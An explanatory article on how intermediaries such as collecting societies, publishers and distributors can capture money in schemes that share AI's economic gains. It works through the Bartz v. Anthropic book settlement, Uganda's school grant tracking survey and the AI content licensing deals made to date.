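# Intermediary capture in schemes for sharing the economic gains of AI

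## The schemes and the intermediaries they rely on

Intermediary capture occurs when a body that passes money from a payer to a scheme's intended recipients keeps more than its service costs, or steers the money to itself, its controllers or a favoured group. Economists have long studied the problem in company management, lobbying and copyright. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments, companies and campaigners have proposed several schemes for sharing the money that AI systems earn, and nearly all of them depend on an intermediary. This may be a publisher, a board of trustees, a ministry or a collecting society (a body that licenses works for many copyright owners, then collects and distributes the fees).

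People want to share the gains for different reasons. Some proposals treat payment as compensation to the people whose text, images, music and behavioural records developers use to train AI systems. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) also lists easing the burden of job loss and keeping the gap between AI-leading countries and the rest from widening. Companies have also promised to share the gains. "Broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*).

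### Four families of scheme

Under a collective licence, a collecting society sells AI companies permission to use a large stock of works for one fee and divides the fee among the owners. Under a levy, the law imposes a charge on a product or activity, and an appointed body collects it for a whole group, with no bargaining over individual works. The money may be for creators, who made the works, or for rightsholders, who own or control the copyright and may be publishers, record labels or film studios.

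A data dividend pays people because their data helped to create value. The term has no settled definition, according to *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019), written after the governor of California had proposed a data dividend for the state. A dividend covers people who would never call themselves authors, such as viewers whose film choices train a recommendation system. A government, the technology companies or organisations modelled on trade unions could run it. The choice matters partly because a government may lack access to the data and models that would show whose contribution counted. The implementer can pay individuals or pool the money for infrastructure or education, in which case public officials decide who benefits.

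A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the donations "benefit humanity broadly" and pass through bodies it calls distributors. It says distributors should be effective, accountable and legitimate, and should also suit the developers' interests so that companies feel comfortable signing. That last condition gives companies some influence over who holds the money. Seger and colleagues describe a distributor that might make grants to charities, build infrastructure or hand funds to state governments. The money could therefore pass through two or three organizations before it reached anybody.

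A public wealth fund is a publicly owned fund that holds assets and spends or distributes the returns. It could own shares in AI companies or invest tax revenue from them. Dennis and colleagues include company equity, a global fund, and direct cash transfers among the ways to share AI's financial proceeds across borders.

| Scheme | Who pays | Intended recipients | Who stands between |
|---|---|---|---|
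| Collective licence or levy | AI companies, or buyers of a product that carries a levy | Creators or rightsholders | Collecting societies, publishers, labels, agents |
| Data dividend | Companies that profit from the data | People who contributed data | Government agencies, data unions, the companies themselves |
| Windfall clause | A company with extremely large profits | Humanity broadly | Distributors, charities, governments |
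| Public wealth fund | Companies, through shares or taxes | All residents, or a wider public | Fund managers, ministries, legislatures |

These types of scheme partly overlap. A windfall clause could pay into a public fund, and a data dividend that finances schools is hard to tell from a tax.

### Why the money needs a go-between

Watt (2016) sets out the standard economic case for collective management in *Collective Management as a Business Strategy for Creators*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Before a copyright owner and a user can trade, they must find each other and agree a price. Then someone has to monitor the use, collect the money and enforce the contract. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. If they exceed what the two sides would gain, no contract is made, even if both are willing.

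Direct dealing also repeats the same work. If 20 AI companies each negotiate with a million authors, they need 20 million contracts. If everyone deals with one society, they need slightly more than a million. The society can also sell a blanket licence, a single permission covering every work it represents. This removes the bargaining over individual titles but makes users pay for works they do not want. Watt concludes that the average cost falls as the society grows.

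Distributing payments itself costs money. Suppose AI companies owe ten million authors $3 each per year, and confirming an author's identity and sending the money costs $4. Paying everyone each year would cost $40 million, more than the $30 million owed. A society that saves up five years of payments can send $15 at a time, of which the author receives $11. The delivered share, meaning the fraction of the money paid in that reaches the intended recipients, rises from zero to 73 per cent. If five such groups of payers use the same society, the authors get the same result in one year. Without that scale, the society must hold the money for longer, and with each extra year more authors move, die or lose touch.

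Tens of millions of tracks on Spotify earn about $0.02 a month on average, according to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*. Labels and distributors (firms that place artists' recordings on streaming services) usually require a minimum withdrawal of $2 to $50, and banks usually charge a transaction fee of $1 to $20. An artist with one such track would need more than eight years to reach a $2 minimum, and the lowest bank fee would then take half of it. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* gave the minimum as $5.35 at the distributor DistroKid and $1 at its competitor TuneCore, and reported a complaint that a growing number of accounts held a few cents each.

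Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year and raised the payments on all the others. Those tracks had accounted for about 0.5 per cent of the royalty pool. In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), Joost Poort, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, estimated this share at around $40 million a year. He thought it plainly unfair to deprive small artists of the money, but accepted that many of the payments cost more to process than they were worth. Both judgements can be right, because a fixed cost per payment explains why a few cents cannot reach the person who earned them, but not who should get the $40 million instead.

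Wolters Kluwer's *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century* finds little sign so far that cheaper computing has removed the need for intermediaries. Each transaction has probably become cheaper, but markets have grown more complex and need many more of them. The same review describes an unavoidable trade-off in which the scale that lowers costs also gives a collecting society market power. Members who dislike its terms may have nowhere else to go.

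### Why the go-between can keep too much

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the principal-agent problem its best-known form. A principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make choices that don't serve the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, called bonding. The agent's choices will usually still differ somewhat from the principal's interest, and the cost of that difference is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. The best achievable loss is therefore rarely zero, since an audit that costs $2 million to prevent $1 million of waste leaves recipients poorer.

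Jensen and Meckling wrote about the agency problem between shareholders and managers, but noted that it also arises in co-operatives, mutual companies and government authorities. Collecting societies and public wealth funds take much the same forms.

Schemes for sharing AI gains have a further weakness, which is that whoever pays may not find out whether the money reaches the intended recipients. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical profit-seeking firm that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor never meets the children and has no simple way to learn whether the milk arrived, so the firm's owners can deliver less and keep the difference. An AI company that pays a levy is in the donor's position but has less reason to care whether the money arrives, because it has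 met its legal duty once it pays. The authors who are supposed to receive the money may not know how much the company paid.

Hansmann's remedy is the non-profit form. The law forbids a non-profit to distribute profits to the people who control it, which weakens their motive to cheat. It still allows reasonable pay, so generous salaries remain a possible route for capture. Whether the form helps at all is disputed. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that comparing what non-profit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating is the wrong method. Until this is settled, a scheme's designer has no good reason to accept non-profit status in place of published accounts.

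Recipients could in principle watch the intermediary themselves, but *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why large groups seldom do. The benefit of a common effort goes to every member, including those who did nothing, so a self-interested member of a large group lets others do the work. In *collective action*, Olson (2008) calculates that a member who acts alone receives a tenth of the gain in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

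The same reasoning applies to an allocation rule, the formula that divides a scheme's money. Suppose a proposed change would move $20 million a year from a million authors to 20 publishers. Each publisher would gain $1 million a year, and each author would lose $20. If a lawyer to argue the case costs $50,000, any publisher would be willing to pay the whole fee. An author who paid it and won would save $20 a year for themselves and almost $20 million a year for the other authors.

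Membership of a large organisation does not solve this problem. Olson cited the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby with a few thousand members, in which about 5 per cent of members supplied half the money and fewer than 1 per cent had held 63 per cent of the directorships. He allowed that large groups can organise if they offer members something outsiders cannot have, as the American Medical Association did with its journal and its help in malpractice cases. A collecting society offers royalties, which explains why authors join, but each member still has little to gain from attending meetings or reading accounts. People do vote, because voting takes too little effort for them to notice. That gives residents some influence over a public wealth fund, which foreign beneficiaries of a windfall clause would lack.

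Concentrated interests can also benefit authors. When a large publisher wins a higher fee from AI companies, every author with a percentage share earns more without contributing to the fight. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Publishers can thus help authors when a scheme sets the size of the payment but serve them poorly when it divides the money. Collecting societies have a similar conflict. According to Wolters Kluwer, economists have studied the incentive of existing members to discriminate against newcomers and foreign rightsholders.

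### Fee, waste, redirection and theft

A low delivered share does not prove capture. Suppose a collecting society takes in $100 million and pays out $70 million. Of the remaining $30 million, $12 million might be a fair fee for licensing, record-keeping and payment, because no available alternative could do that work for less. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014), which governs collecting societies, provides a test for whether a fee is fair. Its section headed *Collective Management Organisations* requires deductions to be reasonable in relation to the services provided, and limits management fees to "justified and documented costs".

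Another $6 million might go on two incompatible databases that do the same job. The society can document all of this spending, so a test of documented cost may catch little of it unless someone asks whether the cost was justified. Wolters Kluwer rightly suggests comparing such spending with what direct licensing or a commercial agent would actually cost, rather than with an imaginary perfect market. This waste leaves recipients with less money without enriching the society. It becomes capture if, say, a director's own firm supplies the second database.

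The members vote to send perhaps $10 million more to a cultural fund that supports festivals and young artists. This redirection is lawful and will appear in the accounts, but it amounts to capture if those who control the vote direct the money to their own circle. An employee steals the final $2 million by inventing claimants. Police and auditors can deal with the theft but not with the cultural fund, which can be changed only by changing the society's rules or the law behind them.

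Spotify's threshold is a case of redirection. The company says that its policy helps money reach "emerging and professional artists", which means more of the money goes where it was meant to if the royalty pool exists for those artists. But if the pool exists for everyone whose recordings people play, the policy took money from some of the intended recipients and gave it to others.

### Capture depends on the stated recipient

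In every scheme that pays for creative work, whether a publisher's share counts as capture depends on whom the scheme is meant to pay. Suppose an AI company pays $1,000 to use a book, and the publisher, which owns the copyright, keeps $500 and passes $500 to the author. If the scheme exists to pay authors, whatever the publisher keeps beyond the cost of handling the payment is capture. If the scheme exists to pay rightsholders, the publisher is one of the intended recipients, and its $500 is not capture.

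Directive 2014/26/EU defines a collecting society as an organisation that manages rights for the collective benefit of rightsholders, and its Article 4 requires member states to ensure that societies act in the best interests of those they represent. A society could comply with both provisions while much of the money went to publishers, who are also rightsholders. A politician who announces a levy to help struggling writers, then assigns it to such a society with no further rule, has not enacted the scheme they promised.

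Publishers can reasonably reply that the author sold them the rights, that they took the risk of printing the book, and that the advance reflected the bargain. This supports naming rightsholders as the intended recipients, or naming both authors and publishers with fixed shares, but income the publisher keeps is still not income to the author. The argument is weaker for older contracts, because the parties could hardly have set a price on AI training.

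The same question arises about governments in international schemes. Dennis and colleagues explain that some supporters of sharing AI's benefits want to raise living standards in poorer countries, while others want those countries to have the resources to shape the technology themselves. A $10 million transfer to a national ministry for computing equipment has reached its intended beneficiary if the aim is national self-determination, but if the aim is to relieve poverty, the ministry is an intermediary that still has to pass the benefit on. It is harder still to tell whether money has reached its beneficiary under a windfall clause that names only humanity, because a distributor could defend a grant to almost any organisation as a benefit to some part of humanity.

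## How to trace a payment and calculate the share that arrives

Once a scheme has named its intended recipients, anyone with access to its accounts can estimate how much of the money reaches them by following a payment from the payer's account to the recipient's and listing everyone who holds the money along the way. For a book, the list might include an AI company, a collecting society, a publisher, a literary agent and the author. It should also include people who decide how to divide the money without holding it, such as a committee that writes the allocation rule, because their decisions can redirect more of it than any fee.

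Money can leave this chain at several points, and the formula for the delivered share, D, has a term for each:

- f, deductions: the fraction that comes out before distribution, for administration, legal fees, cultural funds and the like.
- u, undistributed money: the fraction of the remainder that stays unpaid because nobody has identified or found its owners.
- s, the allocated share: the fraction of the distributed money that the allocation rule gives to the intended recipients.
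- w, delivery losses: the fraction of the recipients' allocation that disappears on its way to them, through bank charges, theft or an agent's commission.

D = (1 − f)(1 − u) × s × (1 − w)

The terms multiply because each fraction applies only to what the previous step left. Suppose AI companies pay $100 million into a levy for authors. Deductions of 15 per cent leave $85 million. The society cannot find the owners of 10 per cent of that, so it distributes $76.5 million. The allocation rule gives authors 60 per cent, or $45.9 million, and 5 per cent of that is lost in delivery. Authors receive $43.6 million, so D is about 44 per cent. Subtracting the sum of the four percentage losses from 100 would wrongly give 30 per cent.

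Each dollar should be counted only once. If a publisher keeps half of a payment, that half belongs in s, and including it in w as well would subtract it twice. The allocated share must also be an average weighted by the amount of money each rate applies to. A rule that gives authors 90 per cent of the income from a thousand obscure titles and 10 per cent of the income from one bestseller would leave them with little more than 10 per cent of the total if the bestseller earns nearly all of it.

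Coverage, delay and offsets need separate figures. Coverage is the fraction of the people a scheme might be expected to pay who are eligible. Leaving people out can raise D, since those with the poorest records cost the most to pay. Delay lowers the value of the money that arrives. At 5 per cent interest, $100 in five years is worth about $78 today. An offset is a fall in recipients' other income that the scheme causes. If a levy brings an author $500 a year and her publisher responds by cutting her advances by $300 a year, all $500 arrives but she is only $200 a year better off.

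### The Anthropic book settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* suits this method because the court published most of the figures. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), a guide by the Authors Guild, the American writers' association, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the piracy was not. He let the owners of the pirated books sue as a class over the pirated copies, not over AI training as such, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

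On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement and allowed deductions of about $122.5 million, or 8.2 per cent of the fund (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The class lawyers received $101.6 million, plus $2.6 million for their expenses. Another $18.2 million went into a reserve for administration and other future costs, and each of the three lead plaintiffs received $15,000.

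The lawyers had first asked for 20 per cent of the fund ($300 million), then for 12.5 per cent ($187.5 million). The judge thought a percentage would give them a windfall, so she started from their hours instead. They reported 34,382 hours, about a third of them not yet worked, worth $27.1 million at their usual rates. She multiplied that amount by 3.75 to reflect the risk they had taken and the result they had won. Their reduced request would have needed a multiplier of 6.92. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* puts the award at about $2,953 an hour.

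Two of the judge's conditions could reduce the final deduction. She withheld a tenth of the lawyers' fee until they file an account of the distribution, and may cut it if they work fewer hours than they projected. They also need her approval before spending anything from the reserve.

After deductions, $1,377.5 million remained for 440,490 claimed works. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that this comes to $3,127 per work, as reported in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. The table divides the whole fund by the same number of works.

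| Where the money goes | Per claimed work | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payment | $3,405 | 100% |
| Lawyers' fees | $231 | 6.8% |
| Lawyers' expenses | $6 | 0.2% |
| Reserve for future costs | $41 | 1.2% |
| Awards to lead plaintiffs | $0.10 | less than 0.01% |
| Left for the owners | $3,127 | 91.8% |
| Publisher's half, by default | $1,564 | 45.9% |
| Author's half, by default | $1,564 | 45.9% |

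Nobody claimed 41,970 of the 482,460 listed works. The plan shares the money for those works among the owners who did claim and returns none of it to Anthropic, which raises the payment for each claimed work from about $2,855 to $3,127. Under this plan, u is zero. If some payments fail, the parties expect to redistribute that money until another round isn't worth the cost. Any remaining balance would go to a court-approved charitable purpose.

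For trade and university press books still under contract, the default rule gives half to the publisher's side and half to the author's. With no delivery losses, D = 0.918 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or about 46 per cent. An author who self-published the book or has recovered the rights receives 92 per cent. If the intended recipients are rightsholders, D is 92 per cent for every book, because publishers are rightsholders too.

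The average for all authors depends on the mixture of contracts, which the court did not publish. In an invented example where 70 per cent of claimed works followed the default, authors owned 20 per cent outright and the other 10 per cent were textbooks whose authors received 15 per cent, s would be 0.565 and D about 52 per cent. The 46 per cent figure therefore describes a typical contract and not the whole settlement.

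The author of a trade book under contract lost about $139 to all the deductions combined and $1,564 to the equal split with the publisher. If the lawyers had received their original $300 million, that author would have lost about $225 more. The allocation rule therefore moved far more money than the fee award, although Authors Alliance noted that the fee was the only question the order discussed at length.

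The low cost of administration would be hard to repeat in a levy. The administrator, JND, expected to spend about $15 million, or $34 per claimed work. That is about 1 per cent of the fund when each work brings in $3,405, but the same $34 would exceed a payment of $20.

### Claims and disputed shares

The administrator, JND, put much of its work into finding the owners. It gathered addresses from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices to almost 595,000 potential claimants. Notices that did not bounce covered 99.5 per cent of the listed works. By 16 April 2026, claims covered 91.3 per cent of the works. The Authors Guild contrasts this with a rate of about 10 per cent in a typical class action.

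The 91.3 per cent claim rate counts books, not authors. A work counts as claimed if any of its owners filed, and an author who did not file can still receive a share if the publisher did, according to the Authors Guild. But the settlement's rules, as quoted by a reader on Writer Beware, treat an owner's claim as forfeited if the owner cannot be reached or does not respond. So if a publisher files and the author cannot be reached, the book counts towards the claim rate but the author receives nothing.

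In September 2026 JND sent claimants notices showing what others had claimed for the same books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), by Victoria Strauss, collected complaints made after the notices went out that publishers had claimed half or all of the money for books whose rights had returned to the authors, and all of it for books still in print, where the default gave them half. One author found claims on 16 books whose rights had reverted. If the publisher had asked for half of each, about $25,000 was at stake.

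Strauss suspected poor record-keeping and faulty bulk forms more than greed, and the publishers' responses support her. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about the form and promised to correct it. HarperCollins withdrew claims on reverted books, and JND said several publishers had meant to choose the default. The cause doesn't change the effect on s. Unless the author notices, a mistake about a reverted book cuts the author's share from all to half, and a mistake about a book in print cuts it from half to nothing. A publisher can make the mistake hundreds of times on one form, while each author has to find and contest it alone.

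The court-approved process gave claimants 30 days, later extended to 60, to settle disputes among themselves. Strauss reported that corrections seemed to vanish from the website because staff had to review each one by hand, which claimants learned only afterwards. If the owners cannot agree and JND cannot broker a compromise, the dispute goes to a Special Master, a neutral official appointed by the court. His decisions cannot be appealed, and the contracts submitted to him remain sealed.

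Educational books have no default split, so the share depends on the contract or a good-faith estimate, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. Authors told Strauss that the publishers Wiley and Pearson had claimed 75 to 90 per cent. At those rates the author's D falls to between 23 and 9 per cent, or roughly $780 to $310 per book. Classifying a book as educational can therefore cost its author more than $1,000. A writer of *For Dummies* guides commented on the blog that Wiley had claimed 90 per cent by treating them as educational works, although ordinary bookshops sell them.

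Delivery losses can begin before any money moves. Literary agencies appeared in the records as claimants for 15 to 25 per cent of some authors' payments. Several agencies said they had made no such claim, and one agent suggested that publishers had copied the payment details from old contracts. If an agent took 15 per cent of the author's half, w would be 0.15 and D would drop from 46 to 39 per cent. Strauss also published an email from a firm offering up to $1,500 for an author's claim to a book. An author entitled to the full $3,127 would lose more than half of it by accepting.

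### Excluded books, objections and appeals

Anthropic's pirated datasets held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware, but the settlement's list includes only 482,460, or about 7 per cent. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers used by booksellers and by Amazon. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

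The registration tests follow American copyright law, which allows statutory damages (sums set by the court without proof of loss) only for works registered in time. They excluded many foreign authors, and others whose publishers had neglected to register their books. One author complained on social media that her publisher had failed to register three of her books, which she estimated cost her $4,500, and would still take half the payment for the two it had registered. The Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to compensate authors for settlement money they lost because it failed to register their books. D omits these losses because no money for the unregistered books entered the fund.

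Multiplying 7 per cent by 46 per cent would be a mistake, because Anthropic paid a sum based on the listed works, so the excluded authors did not lose their money to an intermediary. They also kept their right to sue. When objectors asked the judge to add their books, she replied that people outside the class had no standing to object and that the settlement left their claims intact. That right is probably not worth much to an author with one unregistered book and no lawyer.

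The court received 54 objections and comments. Those who thought $1.5 billion was too little pointed to the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 per work. The judge replied that the class might have lost at trial and received nothing, that appeals could take years, and that a verdict of many billions might fail on constitutional grounds. She also noted that $3,000 was four times the most common award in copyright cases.

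Two objectors to the plan for dividing the money argued that the Special Master would favour publishers and that the process left out authors' agents. The judge said she had reviewed the Special Master's credentials and his declaration that he had no conflict of interest. Authors complained much more widely online about the default split, which is based on publishers' legal ownership of the rights they license. Strauss called publishers the settlement's big winners and cited Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list. Bloomsbury would collect about $21 million at $1,500 a title, assuming every title is claimed and the publisher is entitled to half of each payment.

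Lawyers brought most of the appeals that followed. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that two law firms that had helped win the settlement challenged their exclusion from the fee award. Judge Alsup had worried about the number of extra firms seeking money from the fund, and the court paid only the lawyers it had appointed. One of the appeals does not seek to change the total, so if it succeeded, it would move money between lawyers and leave f at 8.2 per cent. A class member filed a notice of appeal on 31 August, objecting to the registration rule, the size of the payments and the fees.

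The lawyers told the court a month in advance that the first payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). On 23 November the Authors Guild announced that owners of undisputed works would receive $2,203.56 per work that week, about 70 per cent of the total. Owners of disputed works have to wait for a later round, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

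The 70 per cent follows Anthropic's payment schedule, under which $1.05 billion was due by September 2026. The last $450 million was due by September 2027, but Anthropic must now deposit it within 30 days of its stock market listing in November. The money paid in and the money paid out must therefore be compared over the same period. An author with a half share would have about $1,102 after the first round, which is 32 per cent of the book's portion of the full $1.5 billion, but 46 per cent of its portion of the money due from Anthropic so far. Reporting 32 per cent as the delivered share would treat delayed money as lost. The delay is still long, since Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022.

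### Measuring what arrived: school grants in Uganda

All these figures come from the payers. None of them shows how much reached the authors' accounts, and the calculation assumed that w was zero. Checking this requires asking recipients what they received and comparing it with what the payer sent.

*Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) traces a grant that Uganda's central government sent through district offices to primary schools for textbooks, chalk and other supplies. The grant was set at 2,500 shillings for each younger pupil and 4,000 for each older one. Reinikka and Svensson used a method they called a public expenditure tracking survey. The survey was carried out in 1996 and covered 250 of the roughly 8,500 government primary schools for the years 1991 to 1995. For each school, they divided the grant received by the grant the government intended it to have.

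Schools received 13 per cent of their entitlement on average, though the average had risen to 22 per cent by 1995. In a given year, 73 per cent of schools got less than 5 per cent, and only 10 per cent got more than half. Most schools got nothing, which a single figure for the whole programme would not show.

The survey also showed that the money disappeared between the district offices and the schools, the only stage for which the districts had no reliable accounts. Cheque records showed that the central government had released the grants almost in full, and district records confirmed that they had arrived. The schools kept better records. Parents supplied more than 60 per cent of school spending and demanded to know where it went, and no official used the records to set future grants, so headteachers had little reason to understate what they received. Most of the support came as goods,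 so the researchers valued textbooks and stationery at market prices.

Reinikka and Svensson checked whether districts had spent the missing grant money on something more urgent, and found no rise in other spending. No district reported unspent grants or returned any. Most parents and teachers did not know that the grant existed, so they are unlikely to have agreed to give it up. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the money paid for political patronage and higher allowances for councillors. Teachers did know what their salaries should be, and officials could not withhold those without a public quarrel. Even so, a separate check of the payroll found that 20 per cent of salary money in 1993 went to teachers who did not exist.

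Schools in better-off communities received more of their entitlement. The researchers attributed this to bargaining, because schools with richer parents could press district officials harder. A World Bank analysis based on budget figures had concluded that the poorest and richest fifths of households benefited about equally from primary school spending. When the budgeted grants were replaced with the amounts the survey found had arrived, spending favoured the better-off. The national average of 13 per cent could not have revealed this, so a survey of authors should report results separately for those with and without agents, and for large and small publishers.

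### What tracing cannot show

Tracing measures what share of a payer's money arrives, not whether the payer put in enough. At the usual award of $750 a work, the listed books would have brought in about $362 million, and at the legal maximum about $72 billion. Authors would receive more from 46 per cent of $1.5 billion (about $690 million) than from 92 per cent of $362 million (about $333 million).

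The share that arrives can also rise while the amount lost barely falls. A second survey, in 2002, found that Ugandan schools had received about 80 per cent of the grant in 2001, after reforms that included publishing the grants in newspapers. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, calculated that the amount diverted had fallen by only about 12 per cent after inflation, because the total grant had grown from about 8 billion shillings to nearly 39 billion. Schools were far better off, but officials were still diverting roughly 7 billion shillings a year. A designer should therefore publish the amount lost next to D.

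The surveys could not fully explain the improvement either. Hubbard notes that between the two surveys, the government had replaced a single block grant to each district, which required no account of how the district spent it, with separate conditional grants. Donors had attached conditions to their aid, and the government had made primary schooling free for up to four children in each family. Free schooling meant that schools lost the compulsory fees that had paid for much of their budget, and the government doubled the grant per pupil to compensate. A headteacher could therefore truthfully report receiving four-fifths of a much larger grant even though the school's total budget had not grown by four-fifths.

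The method also depends on independent records at both ends of the payment. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the lawyers will publish the amount each claimant received, according to Pawlak. That will settle most questions about the first payment out of the fund, but it won't show what happens to the money after it reaches the claimant. If a publisher collects the whole sum for a book and owes the author half, only the author's bank statement can show whether it arrived. A tracking survey would need to sample authors from the list of works, including those who never filed a claim, because a sample of successful claimants would miss the people with the most to lose.

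## Who is paid when AI companies buy content

Outside the courts, AI companies buy content under private contracts with the firms that hold it, such as news groups, academic publishers, picture libraries and online forums. These deals are the baseline for judging a sharing scheme. Authors would gain from a levy that gave them only 40 per cent of its money if it replaced private deals of the same size that gave them 10 per cent.

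Some of the prices are public. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026), written for a trade association of online publishers, reports that OpenAI pays News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, an estimated $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times about $20 million a year, and OpenAI pays the magazine publisher People Inc. at least $16 million a year. In each case the money goes to the publisher, and what its writers receive depends mostly on terms they accepted before anyone was buying training data.

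### Who has the right to sell

Under American law, an employer counts as the author of anything an employee writes as part of the job, a rule known as work made for hire. A staff reporter at The Wall Street Journal has no copyright in her articles, so News Corp can license them without asking her or paying her more. A freelance journalist owns an article until she signs the rights away, which many publications require before printing it. A novelist usually keeps the copyright but licenses certain rights to the publisher, and the two may disagree about whether a 1995 contract covers AI training.

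Academic authors often transfer their copyright outright. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Taylor & Francis licensed academic work to Microsoft for $10 million without the authors' knowledge, while Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors asking them to opt in.

Online platforms get rights to content through their terms of service, much as publishers do through contracts. People who post on the discussion site Reddit keep the copyright in their posts, but the terms they accept on joining let the company reuse the posts and license them to others. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and had paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the content. They add that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have changed their terms despite a warning from the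 US Federal Trade Commission that quiet changes might be deceptive.

| Creator | Who can usually license the work | What the creator gets without a special agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reporter | The employer | A salary |
| Freelance journalist | The journalist, or the publication if the contract transfers the rights | The original fee |
| Novelist | Depends on the rights granted to the publisher | The share in the contract, if it covers AI |
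| Academic author | Often the publisher | Often nothing |
| Forum user | The platform, alongside the user | Free use of the site |

In the delivered share formula, the staff reporter's allocated share is zero because the deal with OpenAI never named her as a recipient, so her receiving nothing is not capture. But a public scheme that pays "whoever owns the rights" reproduces the results of these older contracts, so some designers propose claims to payment that creators cannot sign away.

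### Counting the deals

Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals from 2016 to 2025 from company announcements, filings and press reports, and checked them against other public lists. News was the largest category, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the most frequent buyer, with 24. Fifteen deals had a public value and no sign of a share for the people who made the content. Together they were worth $677.3 million. Six deals mentioned a share for creators, but a sum was public for only one of them, at $2,500. The value of the remaining 57 deals was undisclosed.

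The paper concludes that documented creator royalties round to zero, but its table does not support comparing $2,500 with $677.3 million. The $2,500 is a price per book in a licence from the publisher HarperCollins. If the licence covered 1,000 books, the authors would have received $2.5 million. The $677.3 million total mixes periods, since it includes five years of payments to News Corp, 37 per cent of the total, but one year of Google's payments to Reddit. It also counts four deals by the picture library Shutterstock at $25 million each, the bottom of a range that runs to $50 million.

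Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Two of the six deals classified as sharing revenue, those by the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata, share it with news publishers, who may or may not pass any of it on to their reporters. The Shutterstock deals are classified as sharing nothing, although *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) records that Shutterstock has a royalty fund and treats its contributors as partly paid. Four of the 73 entries are disputes, including the court case between OpenAI and The New York Times.

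Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and state that seven paid the original creators while the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries. Their table, however, marks eight deals as paying creators, nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Leaving out the Anthropic settlement would reduce the eight to the seven given in the text. The 17 deals said to reward only intermediaries include a free public dataset and two corporate acquisitions, where the question of paying creators hardly arises.

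The nine deals that paid creators nothing include several of the largest, such as those of News Corp, Reddit and The New York Times. Four of the eight deals that did pay creators set a price per book, music track or minute of video, compared with one of the nine that did not. Pricing by the item makes the money easy to divide because the seller knows whose work it sold. The amounts can still be tiny. At the reported rate of €0.30 to €2 per track, a musician with 50 tracks would earn €15 to €100.

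Neither study can show that creators went unpaid in the deals with undisclosed terms, because a publisher may pay its authors under an ordinary royalty clause without announcing it. Jia and colleagues warn that they probably missed many deals and that their list favours large, English-language and American ones. The counts are good evidence that the biggest public deals rarely promise creators anything, but they can't be used to calculate the share of the money that reached creators.

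### Two publishers that share

The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists 25 per cent of the revenue from its AI licences. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to the journalists' union. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors, who received $2,500 a title. An author whose agent takes 15 per cent of that would keep $2,125, or about 43 per cent of what Microsoft paid.

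If News Corp followed Le Monde's rule, its journalists would receive about $12.5 million a year from the OpenAI deal. However, OpenAI pays partly in credits for its services, which News Corp can use to build products but not to pay journalists. A scheme that requires publishers to pass on a percentage should therefore include a rule for valuing payments in kind. Otherwise, publishers and AI companies will have a reason to prefer such payments.

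### Marketplaces for smaller sellers

Most publishers have no licensing income to share. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, explains why this is so for training licences. A single work adds almost nothing to a training set of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so an AI company gains from negotiating only with firms that hold clear rights to large collections. Even those collections are small beside a training set. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. The $20 million a year that Amazon pays the newspaper therefore cannot reflect its share of the words, and must depend on other things, such as the value of fresh reporting to Amazon's Alexa assistant or the risk of a lawsuit. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from the market, according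 to Price.

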